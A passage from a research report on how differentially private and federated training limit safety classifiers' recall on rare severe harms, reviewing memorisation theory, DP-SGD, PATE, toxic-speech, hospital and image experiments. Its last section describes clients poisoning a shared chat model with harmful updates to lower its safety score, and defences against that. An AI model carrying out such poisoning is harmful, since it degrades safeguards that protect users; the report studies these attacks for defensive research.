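Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining the network without each example in turn, which would take millions of runs. The researchers instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For any training picture, they could then compare the answers of networks that had seen it with those of networks that had not. Comparing the two groups' answers on a test picture shows how much those answers depend on that training picture.

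About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but many of the memorised pictures are odd or mislabelled, so one might have expected them to contribute nothing.

The stronger evidence comes from pairs in which the network memorised a training picture that raised its accuracy on a test picture by at least 15 points:

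| | Digits | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures affected | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Affected by only one training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

When Feldman and Zhang removed the training half of these pairs from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the affected test pictures fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, nearly all of it from those same pictures. This matches the long-tail theory's prediction that memorising one example helps with a few similar ones and almost nothing else. The effect hardly appeared with the digits, which vary little and have thousands of examples each, so the digit experiments with DP-SGD provide little evidence about this kind of loss.

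Some of the pairs exist only because of how people collected the pictures. Feldman and Zhang found that when the effect exceeded 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-copies or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had a smaller effect, and most of those showed different but similar-looking objects.

In another test, they trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then froze every layer but the last and retrained that one on samples of the data. The number of training pictures with a memorisation score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. But the frozen layers had already trained on the same pictures and had probably memorised them, so the drop doesn't show that a private classifier needs hardly any memorisation if it starts from good features. Features learned from public data might work as well for harms that the public data cover, but they didn't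 test that.

### When suppressing memorisation helps

More recent results are less uniform. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training picture a random label and added a small extra layer to predict it. Because the label is unrelated to the picture's content, the layer can succeed only if the network has kept details that single out individual pictures. The researchers then penalised the network whenever the layer succeeded.

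Suppressing memorisation in this way raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but it brought no gain on smaller samples of ImageNet and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues also tried a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few pictures. With memorisation suppressed, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, and the effect on larger classes was mixed.

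This supports Feldman's claim that memorisation matters most where examples are scarce, but the figure of 80 isn't a limit set by differential privacy, because the penalty gives no formal guarantee. The penalty also lowered the accuracy of a membership inference attack only from 64% to 62%. A private learner could do better or worse on a class of 80.

Becker and colleagues also raise two objections to the earlier evidence. Many images in CIFAR-100's test set have near-copies in its training set, and suppressing memorisation did less harm once they switched to a version without these near-copies. They also argue that Feldman and Zhang's score measures how unusual an example is within its dataset. If a network memorises two similar pictures that resemble nothing else, neither gets a high score, because the network could still learn to classify either one from the other. The two groups' measures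 were almost uncorrelated, at 0.08.

The second objection bears more on what the score means than on whether the argument holds. At a small enough ε, a private learner still cannot learn to classify a test picture that depends on two rare training pictures. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, extend the theory to such cases. They count how many bits of irrelevant detail about its training examples a model must retain to recognise a cluster, such as a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. With one example the model needs about d bits, and with n examples it needs about d/n, as long as n is below roughly √d. In this problem, more data is the only way to reduce memorisation without losing accuracy.

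Combining this with the definition of differential privacy gives a stricter limit than group privacy does. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a model can retain at most about 1.44 bits per training example. Setting 1.44 × n equal to d/n gives n ≈ 83 when d is 10,000. The theorem leaves out constants, so this is only a rough scale. Still, differential privacy can prevent a model from learning from dozens of examples if it has to find a faint pattern among thousands of unfamiliar measurements. A model that already has a useful description of the data faces an easier problem. For one variant, in which members of a cluster agree exactly on certain yes-or-no features, the number of bits needed falls by a factor of four with each added example.

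It is hard to know which of these idealised problems real data resemble, and a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, calls it unclear how far such settings apply to typical datasets. Evidence is also much scarcer for text than for images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) seems to be the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation in a language model that sorts questions by topic, its accuracy on new questions did not improve.

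### Accuracy on small subpopulations

Feldman's theory concerns overall error. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, ask what happens to the smallest subpopulations when a private model is accurate overall. In their model, the data contain a few large subpopulations and a great many tiny ones. They prove that for ε up to about 1.1, some datasets of this kind force error on the tiny subpopulations to be at least 50 percentage points higher than overall error, which can itself be below 2.5%. The proof assumes that the learner makes no mistakes on subpopulations it has seen more than once, and that there are many possible labels, so the result doesn't apply directly to a harmful-or-harmless classifier.

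A second result gives the number of sightings below which private learners often fail. It is the smaller of

(ln 2)/ε and ln(1/(2δ))

rounded down. If a subpopulation appears fewer times than that and has two equally likely labels, any private learner gets it wrong more than a sixth of the time. The threshold is 6 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it is zero, which means no limit, and with δ at one in a million it never exceeds 13 however small ε is. Like the group-privacy formula, this result restricts learning from a handful of examples and is silent about hundreds.

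Sanyal and colleagues also describe a simple private learner whose accuracy can rise quickly with more examples. It flips each training label at random with a fixed probability, then gives every subpopulation the majority label among its examples. For ε = 1, it has to flip about 27% of the labels. It is right 73% of the time with one example from a subpopulation, and 95% of the time with 11. At ε = 0.1, it flips 47.5% of the labels and needs roughly 1,100 examples to reach 95%. This learner has a great advantage over a neural network, though, because it is given the subpopulation each example belongs to.

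In experiments on artificial data, photographs and law-school records, stricter privacy generally widened the accuracy gap between small subpopulations and the rest when the model was reasonably accurate overall. Under very strict privacy the gap could close again, but only because the model did badly on everyone. The law-school experiment used random forests, which are not trained with DP-SGD, so the pattern isn't limited to that algorithm.

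The most useful result for safety is that some rare groups are apparently not hard to learn privately. Sanyal and colleagues divided photographs of celebrities into small subpopulations by 11 attributes and found that private training hurt the small ones badly. When they divided the same photographs by 11 other attributes, the subpopulations had almost the same range of sizes, but the small ones did not suffer the same disproportionate loss. This is probably because the model can use what it learned from everyone else.

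### Which harms are unlike the rest

Many severe harms share features with common material. A language model trained on medical advice, crime reports and novels can recognize a suicidal message fairly well before it is trained on a private one. Anthropic can train weapons classifiers largely on text generated from written rules, which is possible only because people can describe the harm in advance. For such harms, the starting chance of detection is high and the limits above matter little. If that chance is 60%, three private examples at ε = 1 could in principle raise it to 98%.

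Feldman's argument fits best when the link between the words and the harm is arbitrary. Suppose three people start to use the name of a board game for a dangerous chemical. No public text connects the two, so a model can learn the code only from their messages, and at ε = 1 those messages can raise detection from 1% to at most 20%. The privacy guarantee is meant to impose this limit, because a training algorithm cannot distinguish a code word that only three people use from a family nickname, and a method that reliably learned one could also reveal the other.

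The loss is more serious for severe harms than it is in Feldman's theory, which counts all errors equally. Under that theory, memorising an unusual example is worthless if its subpopulation is far rarer than one case in n. A safety team might still want the model to memorise it, because missing one more plan for mass killing would be worse than misjudging thousands of spam messages.

Disguised requests lie in between, because only some of them share a trick. Suppose a test set has 100 disguised requests, of which 60 use a trick that hundreds of training examples share, 25 resemble three training examples, and 15 resemble only one. If the model would catch 1% of the last two kinds without those training examples, then at ε = 1 it can catch at most about 65 of the 100: all 60 of the first kind, five of the 25, and probably none of the 15.

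New combinations of disguises could add to the loss. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it has memorised to handle examples it has never seen. If so, a classifier that fails to memorise two unusual disguises may also miss a request that uses both.

A developer could estimate the mix with a version of Feldman and Zhang's experiment. The developer would fine-tune many copies of the classifier without privacy, each on a random 70% of the rare examples, and record which detections disappear when a particular example is missing. Near-duplicate examples would have to be kept or left out together, because otherwise the classifier could learn the same detection from the one that remained. Any decision about the released model that relied on these classifiers would count against the privacy budget.

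## Tests on toxic-speech, medical and image classifiers

In some experiments, privacy-preserving training made real classifiers perform worse even with thousands of training examples, far more than the handful to which group privacy applies. However, one large set of experiments found hardly any loss in performance. None of these experiments measured recall on suicide, child abuse or weapons. The closest evidence comes from classifiers of rude comments, hospital records and photographs.

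### Toxic comments

In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024), Islam, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to detect toxic speech. They retrained only its last layers, about 7.6 million of its 109 million parameters, and averaged the results of three runs at each of five privacy levels.

One dataset, Jigsaw, consists of online comments, which count as toxic if they are rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The other, from Berkeley, contains hate speech and harmless posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

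| Dataset and training | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, ordinary | 80.9% | 8.0% | 91.1% | 0.946 |
| Jigsaw, ε up to 9 | 76.8% | 10.2% | 88.7% | 0.920 |
| Jigsaw, ε up to 0.5 | 64.2% | 11.1% | 87.0% | 0.872 |
| Berkeley, ordinary | 62.3% | 12.0% | 80.7% | 0.855 |
| Berkeley, ε up to 9 | 46.9% | 8.6% | 78.7% | 0.813 |
| Berkeley, ε up to 0.5 | 37.1% | 6.9% | 77.2% | 0.790 |

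On Jigsaw, the most private model caught fewer toxic comments and wrongly flagged more harmless ones. A change in threshold alone can't increase both kinds of error, so the model had become worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. It missed about 1,300 more of the 7,777 toxic comments in the test set, but accuracy fell by only four percentage points.

The Berkeley result is harder to interpret because false positives fell along with recall. Islam and colleagues write that false positives rose, but their results show a fall from 12.0% to 6.9%. A stricter threshold would explain part of the fall in both, but not all of it, because AUC fell too.

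A rough way to separate the two effects is to assume, as before, that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. This assumption reproduces all six AUC figures in the table to within 0.01. At the ordinary model's false-positive rate of 12%, the most private Berkeley model would have had about 49% recall. So about half of its 25-point fall came from the threshold, and a developer could have recovered that half by adjusting the threshold. On Jigsaw, the same correction makes the loss larger. At the ordinary model's false-positive rate of 8%, the private model's recall would have been about 57%, a loss of 24 points instead of the reported 17.

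By the same estimate, a service that could tolerate only 1% false positives would have a larger drop in recall on Jigsaw, from 48% to 23%.

Toxic comments are more common and less severe than the harms that matter most in this report. They made up 8% of the Jigsaw test set. They made up a third of the training data because the researchers had discarded most of the harmless comments. The model had 72,167 toxic examples to learn from, so it should have been far from any limit that differential privacy imposes. The same training method would probably do worse with 500 suicidal messages, unless those were much easier to recognise.

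Results on the two datasets roughly fit the earlier guide that a category's signal depends on its number of examples multiplied by ε. The Berkeley training set had 7,618 hateful comments, so training on it at ε = 9 should be about as hard as training on Jigsaw at ε = 1. AUC fell by 0.04 on Berkeley and 0.06 on Jigsaw at those settings.

### Identity groups and flattering fairness scores

Islam and colleagues also looked at comments that mention men, women, transgender people, and white, Black or Asian people. Their Jigsaw results show that private training doesn't always hurt the smallest groups most. AUC fell least within comments about transgender and Asian people, which had only 445 and 640 training examples. At the strictest privacy setting, it fell by 0.008 for comments about transgender people and 0.016 for comments about Asian people, compared with 0.097 for comments about men.

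This is weak evidence that small groups are safe. The test set had only 26 toxic comments about transgender people and 21 about Asian people, and the ordinary model was already much worse at judging comments about transgender people than comments about men. Private training nearly closed that gap by making the model worse on comments about men. It widened other gaps, such as the difference in AUC between comments about Black people and comments about Asian people, which grew from 0.077 to 0.142.

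The kind of error also differed between groups. Toxic comments about men dropped furthest in the ranking relative to harmless comments about anyone else, which leads to missed toxic comments. For comments about Black people, the larger change was that harmless ones moved up relative to toxic comments about others, which leads to false alarms.

Meanwhile, some fairness scores improved. One of them, equality of odds, compares a group's recall and false-positive rate with everyone else's, and a score of 1 means that they match. For comments about transgender people on Jigsaw, it rose from 0.818 at ε = 9 to 0.952 at ε = 0.5. This happened because the gap between groups can narrow when recall falls for both. If recall falls from 80% to 40% for one group and from 60% to 30% for another, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. A classifier that flags nothing gets a perfect score. Islam and colleagues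 conclude that the higher score mainly reflects the model's declining ability to separate toxic from harmless comments.

Another score, demographic parity, rose on the Berkeley data for a similar reason. This score compares how often a model flags comments about different groups, and the share of all comments that the model flagged had dropped from about 26% to 16%. Anyone who judges a private safety classifier by the gaps between groups should therefore also ask for each group's recall.

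### Deaths in intensive care

Hospital data allow a more direct comparison of a common outcome with a rare one. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) used the first 24 hours of records from 21,877 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in the unit and who would stay more than three days. About 7% died, and nearly half stayed more than three days.

| Outcome and model | AUC, ordinary | AUC, ε above 100,000 | AUC, ε of about 3 |
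|---|---|---|---|
| Death, logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Death, neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Long stay, logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Long stay, neural network | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At ε of about 3, the neural network lost about 90% of its advantage over guessing when predicting deaths, but only about a third when predicting long stays. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, lost about 70% for deaths and 50% for long stays. The area under the precision-recall curve for deaths fell from 0.35 to 0.11 or 0.12, while guessing would have scored about 0.07. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that private training hurts predictions of rare outcomes more than predictions of common ones, although death and length of stay also differ in ways other than frequency.

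The middle column is reason for caution about the method, because the neural network had already lost most of its ability to predict deaths at an ε above 100,000, which is too high to protect anyone. Results were even worse for chest X-rays. A network trained to recognise 14 diseases in 112,120 images had an average AUC of 0.84 without privacy, 0.51 at ε of about 174,000 and 0.49 at ε = 0.84. With private training, no disease scored above 0.54, including hernia, which appears in about 0.3% of the images and was the disease the ordinary network recognised best (AUC 0.98).

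Because the failure was so complete even with essentially no privacy, the training set-up probably caused it. Suriyakumar and colleagues took the X-ray network's settings from an earlier study of ordinary training. They used batches of 64 and clipped the average gradient of every four examples instead of clipping each example's gradient, so a batch could contribute at most 16 times the clipping limit. That is a quarter of the usual maximum, while the amount of noise stayed the same. For logistic regression, they also tried a private method that adds noise once, to the function minimised in training. At the loose setting it kept an AUC of 0.81 for predicting deaths, but at ε = 3.54 it did worse than DP-SGD.

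The fairness scores again overstated the model's fairness. In the most private logistic regression for deaths, the gaps between white and Black patients in recall, false alarms and the share flagged were all zero, as they would be if the model predicted that everyone would survive. The researchers therefore also estimated how much each training record helped or harmed each prediction. Under private training, the most helpful records for predicting deaths shifted from those of patients who had died to those of survivors. For predictions about Black patients, they shifted from those of other Black patients to those of white patients.

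### Thirty men

Private training can harm small groups, but how small probably depends on how much the group has in common with everyone else. In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect smiles in 30,000 photographs of celebrities. They varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1% and kept the share of smiling faces at half.

Farrand and colleagues conclude that private training can harm groups unequally even when the data are only mildly imbalanced and the privacy guarantee is loose. When men made up 30% of the training set, private training at ε = 16.2 or 4.98 widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about five percentage points. Scarcity can't be the cause, because the training set still contained 9,000 men. The gap hardly changed as the share of men fell to 1%, or 300 men, and jumped only when 30 were left, to 19 points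 at ε = 16.2 and 52 points at ε = 4.98.

The figure of 52 calls for some caution, because it means the model was right about fewer than half the men, which is worse than tossing a coin. The general pattern is still plausible, because a man's smile looks much like a woman's. The network can learn most of what it needs from the women, and a few hundred men are enough for the rest.

A rare kind of harm may not have this advantage. The men were a minority among both smiling and non-smiling faces, but both expressions were common. In a safety classifier's training data, harmful messages are themselves rare, and the model learns little from harmless ones about what a disguised weapons request looks like.

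At ε = 1.15, the smile detector performed so poorly that its results for the groups became more equal again. When men made up 10% of the data, its overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 92% for the ordinary model.

### Training through votes

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) is a private method that adds no noise to gradients:

1. Split the private data into separate parts and train an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each part.
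2. Have every teacher label the same examples from a public dataset that has no labels.
3. Add noise to the vote counts for each example and keep the label that comes out ahead.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the public examples with these labels, and release only the student.

Each person's data go to one teacher and can change only that teacher's votes, so a modest amount of noise hides them.

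*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on handwritten digits, with 500 eights and 5,000 of every other digit. At ε = 0.5, 5 and 15, PATE was roughly twice as accurate on the eights as DP-SGD. The researchers suggest that DP-SGD destroys the rare class's signal at every training step, while PATE's teacher models train without noise and make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the teachers vote.

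The advantage disappeared on photographs of house numbers. Both methods recognised fewer than 5% of the eights, even though the training set had 2,500 of them. An ordinary network should learn a digit from that many examples, so I would not conclude much about privacy from their similarly poor results.

Accuracy on a rare category depends heavily on the number of teachers. With 50 teachers, each got about ten of the 500 eights. With 250, each got two, and accuracy on the eights fell almost to zero. Ten teachers gave the best result, but noise does more damage when there are fewer teachers. Noise of five votes can overturn a vote of ten but hardly matters among 250.

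PATE is also limited in what it can learn from a handful of people. If three conversations contain a new code word for a chemical, at most three of 50 teachers can learn it, and the rest outvote them. The student also needs public examples of the harm, and a random sample of ordinary text may contain almost none.

Public data also complicate the comparison, because DP-SGD normally doesn't use any. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) removes this difference by pretraining a DP-SGD variant on the same public data that a PATE variant used. The DP-SGD variant was then about one percentage point less accurate on handwritten digits (96% versus 97%) and about ten points more accurate on house numbers (roughly 75% versus 65%). These are overall accuracies, so they don't show which method is better for a rare class.

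A second paper titled *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) tested image generators and also found that both methods caused uneven harm, though PATE caused much less. But as privacy became stricter, the PATE generator increased the imbalance between large and small classes, while the DP-SGD generator reduced it. A developer who used PATE to produce synthetic training data could end up with even fewer examples of a rare harm.

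### Chest X-rays with better training

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a network with differential privacy on two large collections of chest X-rays, after it had been trained on 14 million public pictures of ordinary objects.

| X-ray collection | AUC, ordinary | AUC, ε = 8 | AUC, ε = 1 |
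|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (224,000 images) | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR (377,000 images) | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues' network was also pretrained on public images, but its performance collapsed even with practically no privacy protection. Berrada and colleagues' network lost less than two points of AUC at ε = 8. They credit four changes, the most important being a network without batch normalisation, a common component that doesn't work with DP-SGD because it mixes information between examples. They also used batches of 4,096, tuned the noise level carefully, and averaged the model's parameters over the course of training. The longest private run on CheXpert took 42 hours on a specialised chip, compared with about one hour for ordinary training.

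They then checked whether the small remaining loss in performance was concentrated in particular groups of patients. For groups defined by age, sex, race and insurance, and for some combinations of these, they subtracted each group's AUC from the overall AUC and averaged the result over 20 runs. The private model's gaps were not systematically larger than the ordinary model's. Results varied more for small groups, but the average difference stayed close to zero regardless of group size. With private training, the largest gap was smaller for age and insurance groups but larger for race and sex groups.

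This is good evidence, from a realistic task with far more runs than most of the studies that found harm, that private training need not harm minorities. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because pneumonia probably looks much the same in patients with different insurance, just as men's smiles look like women's. AUC can also hide a loss among the highest-scoring cases, and the privacy guarantee applies per X-ray, not per patient.

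### Five hundred cats

Berrada and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on small photographs in ten classes, and these experiments do more to explain why the studies disagree.

When every class had the same number of examples, the private model at ε = 8 was 81% accurate and the ordinary model 93%, and the private model had larger gaps in accuracy between classes. But when the researchers stopped training the ordinary model early, at about 80% accuracy, its gaps were about as large as the private model's. They conclude that the disparity comes from lower overall accuracy and that better private training will shrink it.

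The comparison with a half-trained model suggests that privacy noise doesn't affect hard classes in particular. But a safety team deciding what to deploy would never choose a half-trained model. It would choose between the private classifier and a fully trained ordinary one, and the private classifier does worse than that one on hard classes.

The conclusion also fails when a class becomes rare enough. When Berrada and colleagues cut the number of cat images in the training data to about 500, the private model was still about 75% accurate overall but never predicted "cat". Cars are easier to recognise. With half or a quarter of the usual car images, the private model did as well on cars as an ordinary model of equal overall accuracy, and it did worse only when a tenth were left. The researchers say nobody knows how small a class must be before a private model stops predicting it.

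Even the missing cats could partly be a threshold problem, because the experiment's results include only the model's final answers, not how it ranked the photographs.

Random variation may also explain some of the disagreement. Across 50 private training runs at each privacy level, accuracy on a single class varied so much that it was often unclear which class was worst. In some runs the model found only about 45% of the cats, although 82% of its "cat" answers were correct. Non-private models of similar accuracy varied less, and averaging the private models' parameters reduced their variation.

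### How much tuning helps

De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that the disparity mostly comes from reusing settings that suit ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tested that claim on five datasets besides the digits, with up to 384 combinations of settings for each.

Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets but narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on only three. It removed the part of the gap due to privacy on only one, which dealt with predicting re-arrest. On the employment data, it improved none of the fairness measures. Still, settings that gave high accuracy tended to give smaller gaps, which fits Berrada and colleagues' view. Private models of similar accuracy also had fairly similar gaps. Tuning for accuracy is therefore worth doing to improve fairness.

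The tests don't show what a better training method would achieve. Demelius and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, with batches of at most 512.

The results differ partly because the studies used different training methods and tested different kinds of case. Private models do badly on many kinds of case when the training method is poor, but a good method can recover most of the lost performance. Groups that share their features with the majority then lose little. The network can still fail to learn a class with a few hundred examples and features of its own, at least when it is trained from scratch. No experiment has yet applied Berrada and colleagues' method to a class of 500 or 50 examples and measured recall at a low false-positive rate. Doing so would show whether a good starting model can prevent these losses for a rare class as well as for a minority group.

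### Modern guard models

Safety classifiers have become larger since BERT. *Prefix Probing* (2025) compares several current guard models, which are language models that screen prompts or replies for harmful content. Llama Guard 3 has about eight billion parameters and WildGuard about seven billion, more than 60 times as many as BERT. No known study has tested a guard model trained with differential privacy.

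The BERT results may be too pessimistic for such models. In Berrada and colleagues' tests, a larger pretrained network reached 88.5% accuracy on a standard set of photographs at ε = 8, compared with 87% for a smaller one, even though DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. Islam and colleagues also used batches of only 64. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which fine-tunes newer language models privately, describes very large batches as essential to making DP-SGD useful. It measures how often the models state falsehoods, not whether they can detect harm.

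Small classifiers, which suit first-stage screening, are also still in use. *Prefix Probing* includes Llama Prompt Guard 2, whose two versions have 22 million and 86 million parameters. BERT remains a reasonable guide to classifiers of this size.

*Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) uses software to rewrite each text so that it reveals less about its author, then measures how well a classifier can still recognise hate speech. Rewriting could remove the wording that gives a rare harm away, which is a different problem from noise in training.

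An initial test of severity may not need new data. Comments in the Berkeley collection are graded on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Islam and colleagues merged the grades into hateful and not hateful, and dropped the comments that annotators found unclear. Scoring the same private and ordinary models separately on the most extreme comments would show whether private training lowered recall more on those comments than on everyday insults.

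## Training across devices and organisations that seldom see the harm

Most of the experiments so far used data gathered in one place. Federated learning leaves the data where they are, which can make a model learn a rare category less well even without clipping updates or adding noise.

### One round in ten

Suppose 80,000 phones train a safety classifier together, and 80 of them hold a disguised weapons request. If the server picks 100 phones per round, the chance that a round includes any of the 80 is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, so in roughly nine rounds out of ten the model has no example of the harm to learn from.

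When the server does pick one of the 80, averaging shrinks its contribution. Suppose training on the phone raises the probability its copy of the model gives to the request being harmful from 5% to 95%. The server then averages this update with 99 others unrelated to such requests. If averaging the parameters roughly averages their effect on the score, the shared model's probability rises from 5% to about 5.3%.

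These small gains can add up if the requests resemble each other. Over 2,000 rounds, the 80 phones take part about 200 times in total. If they all hold the same trick, each of those 200 updates helps with every request, which could be enough. But only two or three updates help with each request if every phone holds a different trick, and the probability then stays below 6%.

Pooling the data wouldn't make the requests any less rare, but it would let the developer go through them dozens of times and draw the rare examples more often. A server without a record of which phones hold those examples can't do either.

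Larger rounds help a lot. If the server drew 5,000 phones from 800,000, and the same share held examples of the harm, a round would include five such phones on average. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention earlier work at this scale but lacked the computing power to repeat it.

### Drift towards "harmless"

Training on the other phones also moves the model away from detecting the harm. A phone with only harmless messages can reduce its training error by making the model classify everything as harmless, and it may make several passes over its data before sending the server an update. The model changes partly through a general fall in scores, which a new threshold would fix. But local training can also weaken the features that the model needs to recognise the harm, because no message on the phone depends on them.

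Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Are Your Own Best Teacher*, measured how much accuracy is lost when data are split unevenly between clients but no class is rare overall. A network trained centrally on ten equally common classes of photographs was 90% accurate. When they divided the photographs so that most clients had only a few of the classes, federated averaging reached 72%, and a more uneven division lowered this to 61%. The loss can't be due to scarcity, because the clients together held as many photographs of each class as were used in the central training.

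Having few examples of a class makes the problem worse. In *FedLTLib*, Lin and Wang (2026) compared 13 federated methods on photographs in 100 classes, where the most common class had 100 times as many photographs as the rarest. They spread the data over 20 clients, most of which had no photographs from the rarest classes. The model trained with plain averaging was 41% accurate overall and 61% accurate on the common classes, but only 6% accurate on classes with 20 training photographs or fewer. They did not train a central model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy on rare classes was due to federation and how much to having so few photographs.

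### Labels that nobody can check

*A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) notes that the server can't see a client's data or inspect its training. A person or software on the device therefore has to supply the labels. In *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2022), Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues propose a browser add-on that labels the tweets a person sees, partly with software and partly by asking the person.

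This might work for insults, but it works poorly for severe harms. Someone planning an attack has no reason to label their own messages honestly, and a person in crisis may not want to answer questions about theirs. Automatic labels come from an existing classifier, which misses the cases that the new training is supposed to add.

Bad labels can make classifiers perform worse. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on data from Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels, the average score of the classifiers that each server trained alone fell by about 13%.

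In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, De Souza Bueno Júnior, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated users who report hateful sentences but never supply harmless ones. The model trained on these users' data was 55% accurate, about what it would have scored by calling every sentence hateful. It did worse than the same model without that training.

A developer with pooled data can read unusual cases and correct their labels. In a federated system, the developer can ask clients to count how many of their labelled examples of harm the model catches, but sees only the total. That total leaves out any harmful message that a client has labelled harmless.

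### One clipping limit for a whole phone

When differential privacy covers a client's whole update, a suicidal message shares one clipping limit with every other message on the phone.

Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose also that 5% of the length of each relevant phone's clipped update concerns the harm, and that all 80 phones push in the same direction. After 2,000 rounds, their combined signal is 200 × 0.05 = 10, while the noise has a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45, which would hide the signal.

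With 5,000 phones per round from a population of 800,000, the same calculation gives a signal of 500 against the same noise. The larger population has ten times as many phones with examples of the harm, and the server picks each phone five times as often, which uses more of the privacy budget. A company with hundreds of millions of users could therefore learn a harm privately when a small company could not, even if the harm is equally rare among both companies' users.

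Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested client-level privacy on their next-word predictor for Reddit, using a month of posts by people who had each written between 150 and 500. The ordinary model predicted 18.3% of words correctly after 1,000 rounds. Two private models were almost as accurate, reaching over 18% after 2,000 and 3,000 rounds.

But the private models used fewer distinct words and favoured the most common ones. They did worse than the ordinary model for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, but much better for people with tiny vocabularies. Most people in the second group had posted emojis and symbols that the researchers had replaced with a single, easily predicted placeholder.

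The researchers' explanation is much the same as for the rare digits. They say that more varied writing produces larger updates, which clipping shrinks more, and that these updates have less in common to outweigh the noise. The same would probably be true of a disguised weapons request.

This happened with very little privacy. The noise in each parameter was only about a hundredth of the most that one client could move the average, and ε ended up above the researchers' usual target of 10. Across the model's ten million parameters, though, the noise had a total length of about 3, while one client could move the average by at most 0.1. Noise strong enough for a meaningful privacy guarantee would probably do more harm to rare words, unless each round included many more people.

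### Defences that discard unusual updates

Anyone who controls a phone can send the server a false update, for example one that teaches the classifier to ignore a particular weapons request. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that when a fifth of the clients training a shared chat model used harmful answers, the model's score on a rule-based safety test fell from 91 to 61.

Many defences look for updates that differ from the rest. One replaces the average of each parameter with the median. If 99 phones leave a parameter near 0 and one phone pushes it to 1, the average is about 0.01 and the median is about 0, so using the median discards that one phone's contribution. The phone could belong to an attacker, or it could be the only one in that training round with an example of the harm.

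In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) tested such defences without attackers. They divided handwritten digits among 20 clients and made each digit rarer than the one before.

| How the server combined updates | Same mix of digits on every client | Different digits on different clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
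| Krum (keeps the update closest to its neighbours) | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median of whole updates | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models trained with the three defences that lost accuracy had learned only the two or three most common digits. Overall accuracy of 80% or 90% partly hid this failure, which is the clearest evidence that protection against attackers can prevent a model from learning rare classes.

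The problem is hard to avoid. Karimireddy and colleagues require a good defence to recover the honest clients' average exactly when those clients all agree. If 98 of 100 clients send the same update and two send something else, a defence built to withstand two attackers has to return the update of the 98, because the other two might be attackers. It therefore ignores those two even if they are honest clients with the only examples of a new harm.

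Honest updates never agree exactly, which leaves some room for better methods. Centred clipping limits how far any update can lie from an initial guess of the average, so an unusual client keeps some influence. Bucketing averages updates in small random groups, so the defence compares group averages, which are more alike than individual updates. But it lets one attacker corrupt a whole group's average, and if the groups were pairs, a single unusual phone out of 100 would still stand out.

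Later work has not settled the matter. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) warns that current defences can mistake honest clients for malicious ones, and *ProDiGy* (2025) notes that the two become harder to tell apart as clients' data differ more. In *A Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on Long-Tailed Data*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2023) try to reject malicious updates while keeping those from clients with rare classes, but their experiments are preliminary.

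Tao and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise updates that come from harmful text, instead of looking for outliers. With 30% of clients malicious, seven existing defences left the safety score between 52 and 62 on one pair of datasets, and the best version of their method raised it to 92. But an honest client that trains a safety classifier on real weapons requests might produce updates that look like training on harmful text. The researchers tested chat models, so they did not test that case.

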